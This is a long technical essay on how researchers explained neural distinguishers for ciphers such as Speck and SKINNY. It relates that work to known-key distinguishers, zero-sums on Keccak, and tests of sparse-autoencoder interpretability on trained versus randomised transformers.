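In a variant of the experiment, the mask consists of the same 16-bit word twice, once for each half of the block, and the networks can no longer tell masked pairs from real ones. In the last round of Speck, the round key enters the left half and passes from there into the right half, so both halves of the ciphertext contain it. XORing the same word into both halves therefore has the same effect as changing the last round key. This suggests that the networks don't exploit any pattern in how the cipher derives its round keys.

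These experiments showed that the network used more than the difference. They ruled out one candidate for the additional information but did not identify it. At this stage cryptanalysts had precisely measured the distinguisher's advantage but knew only a few facts about the source of that advantage.

### A distinguisher without a network

Benamira and colleagues first looked at the pairs that the five-round network was most confident about. They collected the most common output differences among these pairs and, for each difference, built 10,000 pairs that had it but were otherwise random. The network accepted only about 75% of these, and the percentage was nearly the same for almost every difference. A distinguisher based on the difference table would have accepted them all.

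They then used the known keys to decrypt the pairs the network had classified confidently by one or two rounds, and repeated the test with the differences they found there. This time the network accepted 99% or 100% of the new pairs. At round three, two rounds before the end, 12 of the 32 difference bits almost always had particular values. About 88% of real pairs fit this pattern, compared with 1 in 4,096 random ones, and the network accepted 99.3% of the real pairs that fit. These pairs account for about 87 percentage points of the network's 90.4% true positive rate, leaving roughly three points unexplained.

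The pattern also helped to explain why Gohr's input difference works better than another whose most probable five-round trail is 16 times as likely as the best one for Gohr's. A network trained on the other difference reached an accuracy of only 0.759 on five rounds, compared with 0.929 for Gohr's. Gohr's difference has the most probable trails over three or four rounds, and those are the trails that matter if the network depends on what happens one or two rounds before the end.

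To test this account, Benamira and colleagues built a distinguisher without a neural network. It undoes the last round with every possible value of the 12 relevant key bits, looks up how probable each resulting difference is one round earlier, and averages the results. They built the lookup table from ten million ciphertext pairs, the same number Gohr used for training. The distinguisher's accuracy was 0.930 on five rounds and 0.788 on six, matching the network. On seven rounds it reached 0.603, short of the network's 0.616.

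Equal accuracy doesn't show that two distinguishers work the same way, since they could be right about different pairs, so Benamira and colleagues also compared their answers pair by pair. On five rounds, the two distinguishers gave the same answer for 97.6% of pairs, but with their error rates they would have agreed on about 87% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The six-round result is stronger evidence of similarity, because they agreed on 95% of pairs when unrelated mistakes would have produced only about 67% agreement.

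The same paper gives a second explanation, which replaces the network piece by piece. The first layer mostly computes XORs of the four words it receives. A standard method based on decision trees can replace the final layers with little loss. Benamira and colleagues replaced the ten blocks in between with about 150 tables, each covering only 16 or 18 of the 64 input bits and listing how likely a pair with those bit values is to be real. They chose the bits with saliency maps and similar methods, so this explanation still needs the trained network as a starting point.

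This second version reached accuracies of 0.923 on five rounds and 0.779 on six. It reportedly agreed with a network on 97.5% of five-round pairs, but this is hard to reconcile with the published error rates. The second version accepted 95.5% of real pairs and 10.9% of random pairs, while the network accepted 90.4% and 4.6%. Two distinguishers with those rates can agree on at most about 94% of pairs, so the agreement figure presumably refers to a network with a different balance of errors.

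### The missing information

Benamira and colleagues suggested that the network had learned a mixture of differential and linear cryptanalysis, in which it uses parities of difference bits to distinguish ciphertexts. Bao, Lu and colleagues objected in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (2023) that this cannot be the whole explanation. A distinguisher that uses only output differences cannot outperform the full difference table, but the network does, so it must also use the values of individual ciphertexts.

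They worked out that anyone who sees a ciphertext can calculate one of the two numbers that went into the last addition, without knowing the key. Both halves of the ciphertext contain the unknown last round key, so neither half is informative alone, but the key cancels when the halves are XORed. In Speck, the result is the previous round's right half, rotated by two positions.

A small example shows why that number matters. Suppose two additions use the same y, with values of x that differ only in the lowest bit. If y is even, neither addition carries from the lowest bit, so the two sums differ only in that bit. If y is odd, one addition carries and the other doesn't, so the sums differ in the next bit as well. Averaged over all y, the second-lowest bits of the sums differ half the time, and the difference table records this average. Someone who knows y knows which case applies, so for them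 the probability of a particular output difference is either double the figure in the table or zero.

At higher bit positions, the carry depends on the bits below, but it can often be deduced from neighbouring bits of y and from the differences. The analyst must also predict the difference in x, which isn't visible in the ciphertexts. The biased bits two rounds before the end make this possible, so the new explanation includes the pattern that Benamira and colleagues found. The steady 75% in their experiment also makes sense if two particular bits matter and the network rejects one of their four combinations.

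The argument resembles the one about fixed keys in differential cryptanalysis, and Bao and colleagues note that some of their conditions correspond to the parities that Beyne and Rijmen track.

Bao and colleagues built two distinguishers from this account. One adjusts the entries of the difference table using a few short rules. The other goes through every possible difference in x and calculates the probability given y.

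| Distinguisher | 5 rounds | 6 rounds | 7 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference table | 0.911 | 0.758 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| Difference table with short rules | 0.922 | 0.766 | 0.596 | 0.512 |
| Neural network | 0.927 | 0.788 | 0.616 | 0.514 |
| Full calculation given y | 0.936 | 0.795 | 0.624 | 0.519 |

The short rules recover only part of the network's advantage. The full calculation, which nobody had previously thought of doing, beats the network at every number of rounds, but the network approximates it using less time and memory. To classify about a million five-round pairs, the calculation took 44 seconds and 32.5 gigabytes of memory, while the network took 12 seconds and 28 megabytes.

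Bao and colleagues also applied the short rules to the network's own scores, because the table's better accuracy was not direct evidence of how the network works. If the rules contained information that the network lacked, they should have raised the network's accuracy as they had raised the table's. The network's accuracy stayed the same on four rounds and fell slightly on five to seven, which suggests that the network was already using this information or its equivalent.

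They also tested a version of Speck without the final key addition. This makes the output of the last modular addition visible, along with one of its inputs, so by their explanation the last round should offer almost no protection. A network trained on this version did about as well as the difference table does on one round fewer. Simon, a sister cipher of Speck, has this property by design, because all the values entering its last nonlinear step are visible. In the conference talk, Bao and colleagues reported that the network had an accuracy of 0.815 on eight rounds of Simon, while the difference table had 0.847 on seven rounds and 0.663 on eight.

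The account failed the most instructive check. Some attacks assume that the two ciphertexts come from different keys with a known relationship. Bao and colleagues trained networks for two such relationships that differ only in the last round key, which should not affect accuracy according to the account. But the first network reached an accuracy of 0.754 and the second 0.773. Their calculation gave 0.757 for both, so the second network was using information that the calculation left out. They traced the discrepancy to the procedure that derives the round keys. Under the second relationship, one bit of the last round key was always 1, so it did not hide one bit of the last addition's output. Under the first relationship, the corresponding key bit was 0 only three times out of four. When they fixed it at 0 and retrained the network, the gap almost disappeared.

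In this case, the researchers found a gap in an otherwise successful explanation, and learned where to look, because the advantage was about 0.03 larger than the explanation could account for.

### Parities and carries

Another line of work uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a function of bits into a weighted sum of parities. The size of each weight measures how strongly the function's output correlates with that parity. Fourier analysis can search a trained network for parities like these, as linear cryptanalysis does with a cipher.

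Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction* that if a network receives only differences, the parities with the largest weights are ones that classical cryptanalysts could have used. A network that receives the full ciphertexts can also use parities that include bits of the ciphertexts themselves. This does not explain why a particular parity is biased.

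In *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) answered it by linking the Fourier terms to the carries. They took the dominant parities of a network trained on full ciphertext pairs and rewrote them using the inputs and output of the last addition. The terms fell into two groups, one that depends only on differences and one that also depends on values. The biases in both groups come from specific conditions on neighbouring bits, like those Bao and colleagues had derived from the cipher. One approach started from the trained network and the other from the arithmetic of addition, so their agreement is good evidence that the explanation describes the network as well as the cipher.

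Hwang and colleagues repeated the analysis for boomerang attacks, which join two short differentials by encrypting and then decrypting related texts. They matched the output differences of the positive and negative examples, so differences alone gave no advantage, but the network still learned to distinguish the two. The dominant parities again depended on values, this time because of borrows, which take the place of carries when decryption turns the addition into a subtraction.

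Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, asked instead which distinguishers a learner could find. They defined a class of functions built from parities that covers many traditional distinguishers, and proved that a learner can find any of them in sub-exponential time. Their analysis also suggested that transforming the data before training would make the network's task easier. This led to a neural distinguisher for nine rounds of Speck32/64, one more than Gohr's, which they describe as the first improvement in six years.

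### Integral features on SKINNY

A cleaner success came from another kind of cryptanalysis. An integral distinguisher encrypts a set of plaintexts in which some bits take every possible combination of values while the rest stay fixed, then XORs the ciphertexts together. For a random function, each bit of the result is 0 half the time. If some bit, or some XOR of several bits, is always 0, the cipher can be distinguished from a random function.

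In *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (EUROCRYPT 2026), Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained networks to look for such features in SKINNY, a family of lightweight ciphers. One network worked on seven rounds of the version with 64-bit blocks, each made up of 16 four-bit cells. Each real example came from 16 plaintexts that were identical except in one cell. The network classified every real example and about 0.4% of the random ones as real.

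The false positive rate of 0.4% was a clue because it is about 1 in 256, or 2⁻⁸, which is what eight independent yes-or-no conditions would produce. The researchers then scrambled the network's 256 inputs to see which affected its accuracy, and found that 16 did. These 16 inputs were equal in pairs in the real examples, which gives exactly eight conditions. In terms of the cipher, the total for cell 1 always equals the total for cell 13, and the total for cell 6 always equals the total for cell 14.

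To confirm this, they retrained the network on those 16 inputs alone, recorded its answer for all 65,536 combinations and reduced the results to a logical formula, which gave the same eight equations. For this small network, the explanation therefore covers every possible input, which is much stronger than high agreement on a sample. The task was easier, though, because the researchers gave the network only inputs related to integral properties.

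The networks also improved the classical methods. An integral distinguisher for eight rounds had required 2¹⁵ chosen plaintexts, and a network found one that needs 2⁸. This showed that existing search programs were missing good distinguishers, so the researchers built a more precise program. According to Zhang and colleagues, the features the networks found could be translated into classical form, and analysts could then use them without a network.

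### How far the networks have taken cryptanalysis

Peyrin and colleagues, writing in September 2026, know of no case in which a neural distinguisher covers clearly more rounds than the strongest comparable classical analysis. The nine-round result for Speck32/64 is a record for neural distinguishers only. Bao and colleagues list classical attacks that use ten-round differentials, though these need about a billion chosen plaintexts. A neural distinguisher classifies a single pair or a small batch.

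Peyrin and colleagues tested whether features from short-round networks could help build longer classical distinguishers. An experiment on SipHash, a keyed function built from additions like those in Speck, gave them reason to be hopeful. They compared the parities that a network found with an exhaustive search of parities involving few bits, and the network's parities were concentrated among the strongest.

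Peyrin and colleagues then turned to a published distinguisher for 18 rounds of Speck128/128, the version with 128-bit blocks. It divides the cipher into sections of five, eight and five rounds. For the middle section, networks repeatedly found parities with much stronger correlations than the one the classical analysts had chosen. But when the team extended these parities through the last five rounds, the overall correlation was considerably weaker.

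The piling-up lemma shows how this can happen. Suppose one parity has a bias of 1/8 in the middle section and 1/64 in the last one, while another has 1/16 in the middle and 1/8 at the end. The first has a combined bias of 2 × 1/8 × 1/64 = 1/256. The second has 2 × 1/16 × 1/8 = 1/64, which is four times as much, even though its bias in the middle section is only half as large. Training rewards a network for its advantage on the rounds it is trained on, so it does not favour a parity for being useful in later rounds.

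When the researchers added a preference for parities involving few bits, the classically chosen parity appeared among the candidates in the network's first layer in 9 of 30 runs. So a network can rediscover the useful feature, but not reliably, and its final decisions still relied on the locally stronger features. An analyst who chose the features that contributed most to the network's advantage would have picked the wrong ones for extending the distinguisher.

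Most of the field has been less interested in explaining distinguishers than in finding new ones. *SoK*, a 2024 survey by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, counted 178 publications that had cited Gohr's paper by May of that year. Of the 49 that were peer-reviewed studies of neural differential cryptanalysis, 44 trained distinguishers and nine contributed to explaining them. The survey also found severe methodological problems in some peer-reviewed papers and challenged their results. One of the nine explanatory studies pruned Gohr's network and found no significant loss of accuracy on seven or eight rounds when it had one repeated block instead of ten. Explanations also had practical uses, and other researchers used the biased bits found by Benamira and colleagues to choose good input differences automatically.

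### Equal accuracy as the test of an explanation

The advantage of Gohr's distinguisher was known to within a fraction of a percentage point in 2019, but the first substantial explanation appeared in 2021, the missing information was identified in 2023, and researchers were still connecting the different accounts in 2026. Although the distinguisher didn't explain the effect, it was useful throughout because it showed that there was an effect to find and how large it was.

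The leading papers on the subject settled on a demanding test for an explanation. Anyone who claims to know what the network does should build a readable distinguisher, with every step following from the cipher's specification, and show that it is as accurate as the network. Benamira and colleagues tested their explanation this way, as did Bao and colleagues. The test also measures how much an explanation leaves out. On seven rounds of Speck, the distinguisher of Benamira and colleagues had an advantage of about 0.206, compared with the network's 0.232. It therefore recovered almost nine tenths of the network's advantage, which left room for a more complete account.

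Equal accuracy shows that the information Bao and colleagues identified is enough to account for the network's success, but not that the network uses it. Their full calculation is more accurate than the network, so the network cannot be carrying out exactly that calculation. The evidence that the network uses this information comes from other experiments, such as adding the rules to its scores, changing the cipher and finding the same conditions in its Fourier terms. Comparing how the two distinguishers classify each pair also helps, especially when accuracy is low enough that two unrelated distinguishers would often disagree.

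The test also depended on favourable conditions. Cryptanalysts knew exactly how the data was generated and already had a well-developed theory of modular addition, so they could write down a competing distinguisher once they had the right idea. Nobody has a comparable specification for the text or images on which most networks are trained. Access to all 100,000 weights from the start was of limited help. Researchers got some use out of the first layer, but the decisive clues came mainly from changing the network's inputs and studying the cipher.

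## What a distinguisher means when the weights are known

A cryptanalyst tries to recover the key, whereas researchers trying to explain a neural network, including Gohr's, usually have all its weights from the start. A distinguisher is worth much less then, because anyone with the full description of a function can tell it from a random one by evaluating it once.

### Recovering the weights explains nothing

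*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, compares a network's weights to a cipher's key, and an outsider who can query the network to an attacker who can choose plaintexts. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist such attackers. Nobody designs networks to resist them, so Carlini and colleagues would be surprised if networks did.

They name three differences between the two problems. The criterion for success is stricter for networks, where only recovering the parameters counts. Networks also usually turn a large input, such as an image, into a small output, such as a single probability, so many inputs share an output. The biggest difference in practice is that networks calculate with rounded real numbers, while ciphers do exact arithmetic.

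To score an extracted copy, they choose a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. Models f and g are functionally equivalent at that level if, for an input x drawn at random,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes copying a network of about 100,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 2⁻²⁵ (0.00000003), and the largest error in any weight was under 2⁻²⁹. Later papers extended extraction to deeper networks and to models that return only a label, without a score.

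No distinguisher can separate two functions that agree on all inputs, so a perfect copy of a model would pass every comparison with the original. But a copy doesn't explain the model. Researchers had Gohr's published networks and still spent years trying to explain them. An explanation therefore has to be simpler than the model as well as faithful to it.

### One output is enough

Suppose D holds the complete description of a function f, and the referee has drawn either f or a random function with L-bit outputs. D picks any input, works out f's output from the description, queries the referee's function on the same input and answers "object" if the two outputs match. The true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 1/2^L, so

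advantage = 1 − 1/2^L

Anyone who knows an AES key can distinguish the cipher from a random permutation by computing the output for one input and checking whether it matches the output they get from a query. Because AES has 128-bit blocks, the advantage of this test differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁸. The same test works on a network f with known weights, but networks have smaller outputs, so a random function is more likely to match by chance and the test needs a few more queries. If f sorts images into ten classes, one query gives an advantage of 0.9 and three give 0.999.

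The triviality problem is that this test works the same way for every function, so its near-perfect advantage carries no information about f in particular. Limiting computing time doesn't help because the test needs only one query and one evaluation. Withholding the weights from D, as cryptographers can withhold the key, would require interpretability researchers to give up using the weights.

### Random oracles with a public description

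Cryptographers encountered the triviality problem with hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. A hash function usually has no secret key. Designers often prove a protocol secure by assuming that everyone, including the attacker, can query the same random function, called a random oracle. They then replace the oracle with a real hash function and hope the protocol stays secure.

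In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) looked for a property of the hash function that would justify this hope. They dismissed the most obvious candidate, that someone with the function's description cannot tell it from a random function. No function can have this property, because its description determines every output.

They also showed how the one-output test can make a protocol insecure. In their example, which uses one particular function f, an honest party receives a message, sends it to the oracle and reveals a secret if the answer equals f(message). A random oracle almost never gives that answer, but if f itself replaces the oracle, the party reveals the secret every time. The example stops working if someone draws the function from a large family after the protocol is fixed.

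Canetti and colleagues therefore tried a much weaker requirement, correlation intractability. Some relations between an input and its output are hard to satisfy with a random function. For example, it is hard to find an input whose output is all zeros, but easy to find one whose output starts with a zero, because about half of all inputs work. A family of functions is correlation intractable if every relation that is hard to satisfy with a random function is also hard to satisfy with a function drawn from the family, even for someone who has that function's description.

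No family meets even this requirement. To prove this, suppose each function in the family is described by a string s, and define a relation that holds when the input is s and the output is that function's value on s. With a random function, any given input satisfies this relation with probability at most 1/2^L. With the function that s describes, the attacker can enter s and satisfy the relation every time.

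The argument works only if the input is long enough to hold the description. A network usually has far more weights than fit in one input, but Canetti and colleagues extended the result to relations among several inputs and outputs, provided their total length exceeds that of the description. They also constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real function replaces it. They called these schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that schemes in use had the same flaw.

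### Ciphers with a known key

Knudsen and Rijmen argued in *Known-Key Distinguishers for Some Block Ciphers* (2007) that the designer of a block cipher should care what someone with the key can do. They considered the task of finding a plaintext that ends in s zeros and whose ciphertext also ends in s zeros, which takes about 2^s encryptions for any reasonable cipher. They would not recommend a cipher for which anyone with the key could do this much faster, even if nobody knew of an attack without the key.

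Cryptanalysts have given two reasons for looking for distinguishers when the key is known. The first is that this can reveal a cipher's safety margin, since analysts who can't find a distinguisher with the key presumably can't find one without it. The second is that some hash functions contain a block cipher whose key the attacker knows and partly controls.

When the key is known, the rules of the game have to change, or D would win with the one-output test. Aumasson's slides, *Zero-sum distinguishers*, compare the two versions. In the standard game, D makes queries and answers with a single bit. In the known-key game, D studies the cipher's algorithm with the key filled in and must return a list of inputs that, together with their outputs, satisfy some "nontrivial relation". The list is evidence against the cipher if producing a similar one for a random permutation would be much harder.

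Knudsen and Rijmen described such a list of 2⁵⁶ plaintexts for a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds. In each of the 16 byte positions, all 256 values occur equally often among the plaintexts, and also among the ciphertexts. They built the list by starting from a regular set of blocks in the middle of the cipher and calculating three rounds backwards and four forwards, which requires the key.

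They could not prove that the task is hard for a random permutation, so they stated their result as a conjecture. Solving the nearest problem with a known solution would take very roughly 2⁵⁸ operations and more memory, and would yield only a set whose outputs XOR to zero, a weaker property. Anyone can estimate the advantage in the standard game by running both cases many times, but in the known-key game the random-permutation half of the comparison depends on a belief about what nobody can do efficiently.

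Their second distinguisher, for a class of seven-round ciphers with the same overall structure as DES, has a clearer practical meaning. It finds two plaintexts for which the XOR of four half-blocks, one from each plaintext and one from each ciphertext, is zero. With 64-bit blocks, a random pair of plaintexts has about a one in four billion chance of satisfying this relation. If the cipher is turned into a hash function in one common way, the distinguisher gives two message blocks whose hashes agree in half their bits, with only two encryptions.

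The self-description relation of Canetti and colleagues also counts as a known-key distinguisher, and it defeats every implementable cipher. Knudsen and Rijmen called it contrived and pointed out that it gives designers no guidance. As a rule of thumb, they suggested ignoring any attack that takes about the same effort on every block cipher, since it cannot change how ciphers rank. They left open the problem of finding a formal definition that would cover attacks like theirs "but not more". *Distinguishers for Ciphers and Known Key Attack against Rijndael with Large Blocks* later proposed one, but cryptographers still have no common definition.

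The rule of thumb is still useful for interpretability. When a researcher reports that a test separates a trained network from a reference, we can ask whether the same test, with the same effort, would have worked on any other trained network.

### The zero-sum debate over SHA-3

Keccak, the hash function that became the SHA-3 standard, shows how little a valid distinguisher can matter. Its core is Keccak-f, a fixed, keyless permutation of 1600-bit blocks. The hash function repeatedly mixes a piece of the message into one part of the block and applies the permutation, then reads its output from that same part. In the 256-bit version of SHA-3, the other part is 512 bits long, and an attacker can't set or read it directly.

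The Keccak Team followed what they call the hermetic sponge strategy, under which the permutation itself should have no exploitable properties. But they concede in *Keccak sponge function family* that no practical permutation can literally resemble a random one. Writing down a random function on 1600-bit blocks would take 1600 × 2¹⁶⁰⁰ bits, while any real design has a short description. They therefore set aside distinguishers they call trivial, such as checking one known input-output pair or observing that the function has a compact description. They reserve the term "structural" for distinguishers such as a differential with an unusually high probability.

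*Zero-sum distinguishers for reduced Keccak-f* (Aumasson and Meier, 2009) presented a new structural distinguisher based on zero-sums, which are sets of inputs that XOR to zero and whose outputs also XOR to zero. Each output bit of one round of Keccak-f is a polynomial of degree 2 in the input bits, with XOR as addition. The degree at most doubles with each round, so after nine rounds it is at most 512.

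A polynomial of degree d sums to zero over all values of any d + 1 of its variables. For example, ab + c has degree 2, so it sums to zero over all eight combinations of a, b and c. The term ab equals 1 in two of them and c equals 1 in four. Both counts are even, so the XOR is zero. For nine rounds of Keccak-f, the same sum would require varying 513 bits in every possible way while holding the other 1,087 fixed.

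As in the known-key attack on AES, starting in the middle covers more rounds. A backward round has degree 3, so five backward rounds have degree at most 243. The same 2⁵¹³ blocks therefore give a zero-sum across 14 rounds, five backwards and nine forwards. With larger sets, Aumasson and Meier reached 16 of the 18 rounds that Keccak-f had at the time, using about 2¹⁰²⁴ evaluations. They verified the method by computer for six, seven and eight rounds. It did not seem to them to affect Keccak's security.

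In *A zero-sum property for the Keccak-f permutation with 18 rounds*, Boura and Canteaut (2010) described a zero-sum property for all 18 rounds of the original permutation. They thought it contradicted the hermetic sponge strategy but did not appear to threaten the full hash function. Keccak's designers, Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2010), replied that January that they tolerate no structural distinguisher for the permutation. They linked the zero-sums to their decision to increase the number of rounds from 18 to 24.

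Researchers soon extended zero-sums to the additional rounds. Keccak Team's *Third-party cryptanalysis*, the designers' list of outside results, records a zero-sum for 20 rounds in 2010 and one for all 24 in 2011. The 24-round set had 2¹⁵⁹⁰ elements, and later papers reduced this to 2¹⁵⁷³. This time the designers left the number of rounds unchanged. They comment that the 2011 result does not extend to any other type of attack on Keccak.

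One reason the designers are not worried is the size of these sets. The full set of 2¹⁶⁰⁰ inputs is a zero-sum for every permutation of 1600-bit blocks, and the first 24-round set contained one in every 1,024 of those inputs. The designers hold that only a structural distinguisher needing fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰ queries could threaten the hash function. In *Unaligned Rebound Attack*, Duc, Guo and colleagues (2012) also observed that zero-sums reach many rounds but generally with very high complexity, and that no earlier cryptanalysis had endangered Keccak.

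The comparison with a random permutation is also weaker than it seemed. Linear algebra gives a deterministic way to find zero-sums for any permutation, though Aumasson and Meier knew of no such method. If each input is joined to its output to form a string of 3,200 bits, then among any 3,201 such strings some subset must XOR to zero, and a computer can find it quickly. By Knudsen and Rijmen's rule of thumb, producing a zero-sum should therefore not count as a distinguisher. Keccak-f is unusual only in that its low degree lets anyone specify very large zero-sums without evaluating the permutation.

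An interpretability researcher might value the zero-sums more than a cryptographer does. Cryptographers dismiss them because they don't help an attacker, but someone who only wanted to understand Keccak-f would learn something true about it from them. The zero-sums follow from a correct account of how fast the permutation's degree grows, which can be used to predict which sets of blocks will work. The prediction is sometimes too cautious. On seven rounds, certain sets of 2¹⁰ blocks were enough, although the degree bound gave 2¹⁶.

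### Low loss as a distinguisher

With neural networks, the triviality problem appears even when D cannot read the weights. Training reduces a network's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, so a trained network has a lower loss than a randomised one. Suppose that a trained network identifies 98% of handwritten digits correctly and a randomised one 10%. D runs the network on one labelled image and answers "trained" if the prediction is right, for an advantage of 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. If D uses five images and goes by the majority, the advantage is about 0.99, but neither test shows how the network recognises digits.

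A stricter reference, such as another network with the same loss, forces D to use a difference other than loss. But if D can read the weights, it can still distinguish the two networks by memorising the value of one weight. A researcher can therefore satisfy a criterion that requires only a high advantage without understanding anything.

Knudsen and Rijmen's rule of thumb would exclude both tests, since they work equally well on any successfully trained network. But applied strictly, the rule would also exclude a test for a mechanism that appears in every trained network and in no randomised one, and finding such a mechanism would be an important discovery. The objection to the loss test is that everyone knew the result beforehand, because networks are trained directly to have a low loss, whereas the accuracy of Gohr's networks was a new finding.

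Published work offers three ways to make the criterion harder to satisfy. The first is to test the method instead of the model, by checking whether the method gives different results on trained and randomised networks, as in "Sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised transformers". The second is to replace the model with the explanation, which succeeds if distinguishers cannot tell the two apart, as in "Explanations that cannot be told apart from the model". The third is to require a certificate, an advice string that lets a checking algorithm confirm a property of the circuit. Almost no random circuit has such a string. "The no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle" covers this approach.

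## Sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised transformers

Two recent studies tested whether the standard scores for sparse autoencoders can detect learning. One randomised the network under study, and the other randomised part of the autoencoder. Both used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer revises these lists using the surrounding text. The revised lists are the activations that the autoencoder takes apart.

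### Training a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a layer can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, because each concept has its own direction in activation space and only a few concepts are active at a time. The autoencoder is meant to find those directions.

Researchers first run the transformer on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. For each activation x, the autoencoder computes

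z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder, W₁, turns x into a much longer list z whose entries are mostly zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and a feature fires when its strength is above zero. The decoder, W₂, holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

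loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, and the λ term penalises using many features. Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6) and the decoder contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of 2.8λ. It can also rebuild x exactly from (0.6, 0.8) alone with strength 2, for a penalty of 2λ, so training favours the single feature.

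Newer designs control the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. The usual measure of reconstruction quality for all of them is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation.

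The autoencoder's loss does not depend on what the transformer does with its activations or on whether a person could understand the features, so researchers need a separate score for interpretability.

### Scoring features with a language model

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check, so researchers use a language model instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored 200 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each feature, such as "math expressions", based on up to 15 texts that activated it most strongly. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts activated the feature, when half of them did. The feature's score is the fraction of correct predictions.

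This is already a distinguishing game, in which a language model uses the description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Random guessing scores 0.50, and a score of 0.90 is an advantage of 0.80. But a high score only shows that the description fits the feature. A feature that fires on the word "papers" is easy to describe, whether or not the transformer has learned anything about papers.

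Researchers still often compare scores with random guessing. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) scores the neurons of a new kind of transformer this way and calls an ordinary small model's 0.565 "barely above the 0.5 chance level". To tell whether a score reflects learning, researchers also need to know what it would be without any learning, which can be well above 0.5.

### Randomising the transformer

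Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured that level in public language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of many layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers, and used 32 of them at a time. The researchers compared five versions of each transformer.

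| Version | What is random | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | The architecture and the original scale of the weights |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | All weights | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | All weights except the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back | The same means and variances, plus the trained embeddings |
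| Control | Each token's embedding, with a new draw every time the token appears | The rest of the trained model |

In all three randomised networks, a token has the same embedding every time it appears, even if that embedding is random. In the control, a token's embedding changes between appearances, so Heap and colleagues expected the control to score at chance.

Their main interpretability score differs slightly from the one Korznikov and colleagues used. They marked tokens in each text and asked a language model whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing again gives 0.5. They scored 100 features per autoencoder.

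For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control is close to chance. Reconstruction quality follows a similar pattern. Heap and colleagues show the scores as graphs and don't calculate an advantage, but the overlap suggests that a distinguisher given only the average score would have little advantage.

Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores separated trained models from random ones, and a study of chess transformers in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models. The failure therefore isn't universal, but it is worst for the largest models they tested, which are closest to the ones people most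 want to understand.

The re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, particularly at larger sizes. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the scale of the weights and re-randomising preserves the new scale. A method that separates a trained network from its step-0 version may therefore have detected only the change in scale.

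One common score measures how much worse the transformer predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It can't be used for the comparison because it is meaningless for a randomised transformer, which predicts text badly either way.

The results held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and when they varied the number of features. They also gave an autoencoder only twice as many features as the activation had numbers, and let it use just four at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability score was about the same, so the score did not reflect a large difference between autoencoders, as well as the one between trained and randomised transformers.

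### Features that fire on more than one token

Heap and colleagues expected trained transformers to have more abstract features, so they looked for a measure of abstractness. They took the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation that falls on each token i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained transformers, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised ones, it was usually lower and did not rise.

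Entropy alone does not measure quality, because the control also had consistently high entropy, with features that fired on many different tokens for no describable reason. Comparing entropy and interpretability feature by feature in the largest model separated the trained transformer from the randomised ones most clearly. In the randomised versions, descriptions tended to be worse at predicting features that fired on more tokens. Only the trained transformer also had features that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

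The published examples fit this pattern. Heap and colleagues show three features for each randomised version, and each of the nine fires on a single token in the texts provided. One fires on "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described this feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. By contrast, a feature from the eighth layer of the trained transformer fires on both "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

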